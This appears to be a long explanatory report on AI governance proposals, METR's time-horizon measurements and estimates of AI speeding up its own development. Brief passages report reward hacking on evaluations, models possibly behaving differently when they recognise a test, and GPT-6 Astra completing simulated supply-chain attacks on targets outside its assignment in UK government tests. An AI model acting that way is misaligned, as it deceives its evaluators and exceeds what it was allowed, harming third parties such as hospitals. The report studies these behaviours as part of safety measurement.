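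Some heads of AI companies also want outsiders to check their work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models before release, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Governance* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours transparency laws first, so that lawmakers have evidence when they write stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that this is too slow given Amodei's own forecast that "powerful AI" is one or two years away. California passed its transparency law, SB 53, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. In September 2026 Amodei also called for the industry to pace its progress and pledged to admit outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

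### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

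Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers want these tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. They don't ask for one now. The statement describes its request as building on existing work "to monitor frontier model releases", so it treats monitoring as already under way but needing to go further.

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Jack Clark, who had proposed government monitoring with Whittlestone in 2021, signed as a co-founder of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 names by early August. By one tally on the day of publication, which used LinkedIn for the size of each workforce, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.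 Most employees did not sign, but many may never have considered it, so the low share is weak evidence of their views.

The signatories disagree about what the tools are for. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed while promising to fight any permanent pause. Ball, also at OpenAI by then, said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, says parts of it are deliberately ambiguous to attract more signatures.

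Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, connected the statement to monitoring most directly. He would start with more disclosure about training, internal use and the pace of progress, because voters and officials need that information to make democratic decisions. He added that transparency would not stop an international race.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, found the statement too mild and asked how "oversight" would solve the problem at all. If he is right about the danger, this is a serious objection to relying on monitoring, because people can watch a disaster closely and still be unable to stop it. But it isn't a reason to stop monitoring, and people who expect only ordinary harms have no reason to accept it.

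### The case against

President Trump rejected the September calls for guardrails and, in ChinaTalk's summary, called "the whole thing a conspiracy". Officials and allies of his administration had earlier made a more substantial argument. According to Ball's *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June 2026), they saw state transparency laws as a bigger threat than the catastrophes those laws addressed. A leaked draft order described catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". If that description is right, even a modest law imposes burdens without any real benefit.

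The argument is weaker against laws that also reveal ordinary failures, and the administration's conduct makes the argument hard to maintain. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from the public on national security grounds, days after its launch. Ball complained that nobody, including the officials responsible, knew what a company had to show to get such a model approved. Even a company that dislikes regulation might prefer a published test to that uncertainty.

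David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, wants lighter regulation so that American open-weight models can catch up with Chinese ones, according to MINT Research (2026). He also responded to the calls for a slowdown in September, and ChinaTalk's panel discussed whether product liability would work instead. Liability gives a company a reason to look for faults in its product, because it must pay for the harm the product does, and the company knows the product better than an inspector would. Officials don't have to guess in advance which tests matter, and a small firm with a harmless product has no forms to fill in.

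But liability works badly when victims can't trace the harm. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker may never learn which model the hacker used. Courts also act after the damage, and the company may not be able to pay for all of it. And fear of lawsuits can discourage record-keeping, as the legal advice about engineers' emails showed.

Some supporters of monitoring also want liability. Arnold and Toner list it among their shared aims, because companies have little incentive to make a product safe if nobody is clearly accountable for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposed protecting developers who choose private certification from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. That might persuade companies to let assessors in, but victims of misuse would lose a way to seek compensation, so a lenient certifier could leave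 them worse off.

The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, argues that mandatory audits would protect the largest companies, because a start-up with seven engineers can't afford a compliance department the way Anthropic and Google can. It also argues that most people qualified to staff the auditing bodies work for the companies or for institutions those companies fund. It calls the op-ed a corporate memo from Anthropic and points out that Buchanan is an outside adviser to the company.

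The strength of the complaint about start-ups depends on who has to comply. According to MINT Research (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress from opposite parties introduced in July, would require annual audits only for large developers. A start-up with seven engineers would probably be exempt unless the definition of "large" changed. The staffing problem is harder to answer. Hadfield, who supports outside verification, says the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

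### How wide is the agreement?

Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes audits and licensing as "the emerging consensus". The table compares that claim with what each group has said. A blank cell means the group's statements described above take no clear position on that measure.

| Group | Publishing safety practices | Audits | Incident reports | Whistleblower protection | Licensing | Pauses or slowdowns |
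|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 authors | For | For | For | For | | |
| Normal-technology authors | For | For | For | For | Against | |
| Critics of present harms, according to Arnold and Toner | Would benefit | For | Would benefit | | | |
| Dean Ball | For | For | | | Against current case-by-case approval | Wants a plan ready |
| Joel Thayer | For, in general terms | | | | | |
| Anthropic | For | For, in outline | | | | Wants the option |
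| OpenAI | | For, in outline | | | | Wants tools ready |
| "Pacing the Frontier" signatories | | | | | | Want tools ready |
| The Dossier | | Against | | | Against | |

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wants licensing and auditors with the power to prohibit a release. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, looked for policies that would be worth having even if automated AI research never became dangerous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they support laws on risk disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but aren't sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm.

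Brookings is therefore half right. People who agree on little else support audits but disagree about licensing. No group in the table opposes whistleblower protection, though few mention it. Even the supporters of slowing down AI mostly want to be able to do it later.

Support is narrower than the number of statements suggests, because some of the people behind them are connected. Ball co-wrote the op-ed, published his own proposal in June and signed the employees' statement. Hadfield developed her scheme with colleagues at Fathom, an organisation Ball is affiliated with. Clark advocated government monitoring in 2021, and a company he helped found supported it in 2026. These ties make the four statements weaker evidence of wide agreement than statements from unconnected people would be. They don't make anyone wrong, though, and Ball proposed private oversight more than a year before he joined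 OpenAI.

Supporters of audits also mean different things by the word. Ball would begin by checking whether a company follows its own safety plan. Hadfield rejects that as the main aim and wants something like a crash test, with a government body deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, auditors could block a product. A company might willingly accept Ball's kind of audit but challenge the institute's in court.

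The general public also seems to favour oversight, but the evidence here is thin. On ChinaTalk in September, the journalist Jasmine Sun gave her impression that many people felt AI companies were out of control and thought government should audit them. She doubted that anyone would vote on AI as a top-five issue or have an opinion about funding a particular testing body. A useful poll would ask about a trade-off, such as whether people would accept a three-month wait for a better medical chatbot so that someone could test it first.

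Agreement weakens when someone has to give something up. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone to court to block a California law that requires disclosures about training data. The Knight Institute, which published Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, has urged the court to reject the attempt (Knight Institute, *Artificial Intelligence*). Fist and colleagues want companies to publish much more about how AI research is becoming automated, but they oppose a legal mandate for most of that information. The joint essay calls for similar information to reach the public quickly but doesn't say what should happen if companies refuse. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary sharing to fall short as transparency becomes more expensive for companies.

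Audits have the same difficulty. MINT Research notes that a 48-author framework for AI assurance left open even who would pay the auditors. An audit could also delay a model's release, and Ball points out that companies recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A six-week delay could therefore cost far more than the auditor's fee, whereas an audit that ran alongside development might cause little delay.

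Support for government expertise holds up better when people propose specific budgets. Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI. They report that Thayer's institute recommended $50 million to $100 million. A bipartisan draft bill in June proposed $100 million, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. People with very different politics proposed similar sums, all of them small compared with the billions that companies spend on AI.

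In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had still seen no concrete federal action on transparency, audits or safe harbours, despite the agreement between optimists and pessimists. In June, Ball wrote that officials had fired CAISI's new director within days of hiring him, and that the remaining staff had reportedly spent much of the spring under orders to stop work.

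## Measuring what AI systems can do

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measurement of AI progress, a chart of the *time horizons* of frontier models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (which powered the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

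METR's chart is also useful to people who don't expect extreme risks from AI. An employer considering giving work to an agent needs to know roughly how much the agent can finish, and a ministry planning its hospitals' defences needs to know how quickly agents' abilities are changing. The chart's reliability for these purposes depends on how METR makes it.

### From tasks to a trend

METR published its method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The method uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. A longer one, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how one data format maps onto another and write a script for the conversion. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make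 a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can mark all the tasks.

METR also hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to find out how long the tasks take people. It timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so its researchers estimated those times.

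The hired experts had no prior context for the tasks, which makes a big difference to how long they take. On some real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held more widely, someone who knew the project might finish an "eight-hour" task in 27 to 96 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, suggests comparing the model with a new hire or a freelancer.

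A language model by itself only produces text, so METR next connects it to a *scaffold*, software that lets it run commands on a computer and receive the results. Staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model on each real task six times, about 1,000 runs in total, with limits on time and on *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Limits that are too low would make the model look weaker than it is, so staff check afterwards whether they were high enough.

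METR also looks for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. The process takes at least a week or two, partly because the equipment breaks and some tasks need repair.

METR counts each run as a success or a failure, even when the task produces a graded score, such as the speed of a program. For those tasks, it sets the pass mark at roughly what a skilled person achieved, so a model that falls just short gets no more credit than one that did nothing.

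For each model, METR then fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%. Only the ratio of horizon to task length matters, so lengthening a task from one minute to two lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from five hours to ten.

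Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025 (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year at the older rate and about 17-fold at the newer one.

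### What a five-hour horizon means

On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds to 4 hours and 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two figures determine the whole curve.

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. The odds fall by a factor of 4 as tasks lengthen from 27 minutes to 289, so *β* is ln 4 divided by ln(289/27), or about 0.585. Each doubling of the task's length therefore divides the odds by about 1.5. For a one-hour task, ln(289/60) is about 1.57. Multiplying by 0.585 gives 0.92, so *p* is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.92)), or about 71%.

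| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 11% |

The last row is unreliable because METR's suite contained no month-long tasks, so the 11% comes entirely from the shape of the curve. The top row is nearly as doubtful. Kwa and colleagues say they can't confidently measure horizons at very high success rates, which would take many more very short tasks. Those rates matter for uses such as processing prescriptions, where a pharmacy would need an agent to succeed closer to 99% of the time than 50%.

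The 50% figure also does not capture differences in reliability. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter. A chart of 50% horizons would make its advance look larger than it would be for a customer who needs higher reliability.

The five hours in a five-hour horizon is how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it doesn't have an even chance at every five-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer with a particular task in mind would learn more by giving the agent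 that task a few times than by studying the chart.

### How a reading can mislead

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and it has been running out of them. METR (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and METR's estimate of its horizon, about 12 hours, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned on Twitter that the estimate really was extremely noisy.

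Claude Mythos Preview then got a reading of "at least 16 hours". METR added it to the chart in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Models with true horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours could get much the same reading. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But the suite her forecast refers to can't show whether a model has passed 24 hours.

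Longer tasks are expensive to add. If METR wanted two successful human attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, it would need 3,200 hours of skilled work, assuming nobody failed. But in the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more succeeded, and a similar failure rate could raise the total to about 6,400 hours. At $150 an hour, the human attempts alone would cost about $960,000.

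Scoring rules can matter even more than the supply of tasks. Suppose a model completes six out of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails one. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success and 86% if reviewers discard those three tasks. Test suites have few tasks near the top of their range, so a handful of these decisions can change the estimated time horizon a lot. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on the scoring rule, and METR did not regard its figures as robust. The low estimate would put Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6, while the high one would mean it could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person more than a month of work.

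A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and someone choosing between Astra and a competitor should probably use it too. A security official should pay more attention to the higher score, since attackers won't limit themselves to standard software.

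Tests also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming, has 500 problems from open-source projects. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data. A score could therefore be too low because of faulty checks or too high because the model had memorized answers, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone which error is larger.

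Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, in which case even an accurately marked score shows only how they behave when tested.

A monitor could avoid some of this by never changing the test, but then models would soon pass everything on it. Statisticians who track inflation face a similar problem when people stop buying a product. They can add a replacement and track both prices for a while, which lets them join the two series. METR did something like this in January 2026, when it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. METR reports that most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals, though Opus 4.5 went from 289 to 320 minutes. In March METR found a mistake in its statistics, and the correction cut some recent horizons by up to 20%.

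### Do the tasks resemble work?

Even a test with plenty of long tasks and sound marking might measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is how far a test measures what people take it to measure. METR's chart shows how well AI systems do on METR's tasks, but people often take it to show how soon AI will replace office workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople posting screenshots of the chart that way, and argues that the tasks are unrealistic.

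Lee points out that METR's benchmark, like most, uses well-defined, self-contained tasks with results that are easy to check. In an office, the hard part is sometimes working out what needs doing. One task often depends on another, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

Benchmarks could misstate how fast AI systems are improving, as well as how capable they are. Companies improve their models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This method works best when a computer can check the answers. Companies therefore find it easiest to train models on the kind of task that benchmarks contain, and scores may rise faster than ability at work that a computer can't check.

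Kwa and colleagues tested for some of this by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) looked beyond software to domains including self-driving and computer use. The data were less detailed, but the trends were similarly exponential, with very different horizons across domains.

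As another check on the paper's results, the team repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that the time estimates for the easier SWE-bench problems were too low. OpenAI has since found many faulty problems in the benchmark, so the agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2025.

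METR's best reply to the objection is that the trend matters more than the level. If its horizons are ten times too long for real work, AI performance on real work would lag behind the chart by a little over three doublings. That is about 23 months if horizons double every 207 days, or 10 months if they double every 89 days. A forecaster who accepts the trend would then have to change the dates but not much else.

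That reply works only if the error stays the same size. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is growing, and puts benchmark-based 80% horizons at 33 times those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. But performance on real work is also improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rises from 23% in March to 46% in October.

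METR has begun to test models on much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR published the results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. For instance, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results clearly useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

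Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. His view predicts this result, but so does the view that judgement is simply the next thing models will learn. METR will need to repeat the tests on later models to tell the two views apart. Kapoor's position will be harder to defend if scores on judgement climb as programming scores did, but forecasts based on the chart will lose credibility if judgement scores stay flat for several years while programming improves.

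### How solid is the trend?

The growth rate changes little when other people redo METR's statistics. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

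ErnestScribbler could not test for one remaining possible bias without more data from METR. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need. Because the newest models are the ones that solve these tasks, their horizons would be too short, and the chart would understate how fast AI is improving.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. A model therefore needed little improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, but much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

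If Fithian is right, the chart overstates the progress of 2023 and 2024 and, if anything, slightly understates what came later. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes took 21 months, and much of it fell in the easy stretch. The rise from there to Opus 4.6's 12 hours was outside that stretch and took only 14 months, though the 12-hour figure could be anything from 5 to 66 hours.

Another way to check a trend is to use a different measure of progress, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. By Epoch's estimate, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, around 90% faster than before.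 From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra in September 2026, the rate was about 16 points a year. On this measure, AI progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

A more recent reading found faster progress at Anthropic, where AI now does part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes these figures. Despite the apparent conflict, this reading and the earlier one can both be right, because a company can speed up while the frontier as a whole does not, for example by catching up with a competitor. The two are also hard to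 compare directly because METR had access to models that Anthropic had not released.

Epoch AI compared four measures of progress and found that three had accelerated around 2024. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the acceleration comes from some quirk of METR's suite. But Epoch cautions that these three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies have tried hardest to improve and computers can easily check the answers. They are much weaker evidence about AI progress in teaching, nursing or management.

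Test results are more informative about cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can carry out attacks on their own. In May 2026 it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and results on its cyber tasks were ahead of the trend since 2024. AISI also put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. The tasks are as easy to mark as programming problems, but that matters less here because a real attack also either gets into the system or doesn't. A ministry protecting hospitals doesn't need to know whether AI can manage a team, but it does need to remember that real networks have defenders, who may notice an intruder and respond.

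AISI's tests can also show what a model does without being asked. In September AISI reported on simulated exercises with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) against targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The increase could reflect greater skill, a greater readiness to exceed instructions, or both. The harm to a victim such as a hospital would be the same either way, but OpenAI would have to know the cause before it could fix the model.

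## Measuring how far AI speeds up its own development

A benchmark score can show that a model writes good code, but not how much faster its developer builds the next model as a result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that evidence about this speedup has to come from inside AI companies.

Outsiders may also be studying old models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them when METR published its assessment of the company in November. In its safety document for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated its progress at 1.7 times its earlier pace. METR estimated 1.9 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the unreleased models account for the difference.

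People who expect an intelligence explosion want to watch this speed-up because it could be the first sign of one. It also matters to people preparing for AI's ordinary effects. If criminals' AI tools improve as much in one year as they used to in two, a hospital that needs eighteen months to replace its computer systems may finish too late. This helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, joined the AI 2027 team in opposing secret rapid progress.

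### The feedback loop

The fullest recent account of how AI might accelerate its own development is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

The loop begins when a company gives its models research tasks, such as writing code and running experiments. This has much the same effect as hiring more researchers. The larger workforce finds better algorithms and training data, which the company uses to build models that are better at research or cheaper to run. It can put those models to work almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

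Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million automated researchers, though they consider anything from 2 million to 200 million plausible. They estimate that the chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a researcher's day of work, then divide the first number by the second. They assume that models as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's models. They also count every chip on which OpenAI runs its models, including those now serving customers.

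A large workforce doesn't guarantee acceleration, because discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances. The loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles *software quality*, meaning how much the company's AI can do with the same chips. Economists use the term *returns to research effort*, or *r*, for the number of times software quality doubles with each doubling of effort.

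Suppose a company has automated all its research and then doubles its software quality. It can now run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If *r* is 1.39, the doubled effort eventually multiplies software quality by about 2.6, which expands the workforce by more than the previous round did. If *r* is 0.8, each round adds less than the one before, and progress slows.

Chan and colleagues express this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Once AI does all the research, it simplifies to

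growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

where *A* is software quality and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* reflects how much extra progress a larger workforce makes, and *β* reflects how much harder progress becomes as software improves. The ratio *λ*/*β* is *r*. When *λ* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises as *A* rises.

The paper uses 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so *r* is about 1.39. It assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current doubling time for training efficiency. The table compares this case with two lower values of *r*, keeping *β* and the first doubling time the same.

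| Doubling of software quality | Months if *r* = 0.8 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Third | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Fourth | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Fifth | 7.9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| All five | about 30 | 22.5 | about 14 |

In the last column, progress would be more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, or about 17 months. But the fifth doubling already takes only six weeks, while training a frontier model can take three months or more. Companies can improve a model after its main training, which might get around this limit, but Chan and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of how far that would work.

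The value of *r* is also very uncertain. Chan and colleagues take their figures from a study by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the areas, the 90% interval extends well below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which is a crude measure of the work companies do in private. Computing power was also growing quickly in the period they studied, so they may have credited researchers with progress that came from more chips. But most estimates of *r* leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them could raise it.

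Chips may be a bottleneck too, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and those experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they must grow in proportion, but if they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

### How much can partial automation do?

The equation assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, their part limits the whole.

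In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. No part of the work had reached AL5.

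Suppose a project takes 100 days, and the tasks that AI leads account for 26 of them. If those tasks took no time, the project would still take 74 days, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast (100/74). By the same calculation, a company that automates half the work can go at most twice as fast, and one that automates 90% can go at most 10 times as fast.

This bound holds only if the share of tasks AI leads equals the share of time those tasks used to take. If AI leads 26% of the tasks but they used to take only 10% of the time, the bound is 1.11. If they used to take half the time, it is 2.

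The bound also doesn't cover everything AI contributes. By Anthropic's count, more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, so Claude at least collaborates on most of what it doesn't lead. If the 26 days of AI-led work took no time and the other 74 went 1.4 times as fast, the whole project would go about 1.9 times as fast. A modest speedup in the work people still direct can therefore matter as much as handing over the other tasks.

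The index has weaknesses of its own. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. The models' ratings of their own contribution might be wrong, and outsiders can't check them without the records. Claude's share can also rise because the mix of work changes. Suppose people lead 99 tasks in February and Claude leads one. If people lead the same 99 in August but Claude leads 35, mostly small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share rises to 26% without replacing any human work. Whether this has affected the index depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks.

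### Code, surveys and the pace of progress

Claude's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This share is easier to measure than whether AI led a task, but it doesn't show how fast development is going. A company could let AI write all its code and develop no faster if its engineers spent the time they saved fixing mistakes.

The amount of code produced is slightly more informative. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. In a personal view that some colleagues dispute, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated how much this might increase research output. The simplest version of the model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Research output then rises by a factor of the square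 root of 8, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other research work.

The calculation treats a line of code in 2026 as worth the same as an older one. In an earlier METR experiment, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for that lowers the increase in code to 4.4 times and the increase in research output to about 2.1 times. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, such as code for a diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have programmed by hand. Kwa settles on an estimate of about 2.5 times.

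When researchers become more productive, the company's overall progress speeds up by less, because they still need chips for their experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5 times, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that implies about 40 times. Because these estimates differ so much, even a perfect measurement of staff productivity would leave the pace of AI progress uncertain.

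The measurements of productivity are also far from perfect. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR called the polls very weak evidence. Under Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold gain would make overall progress almost four times as fast, which is about twice what METR found. Staff may be mistaken about their own speed, as were the developers in METR's experiment, who believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

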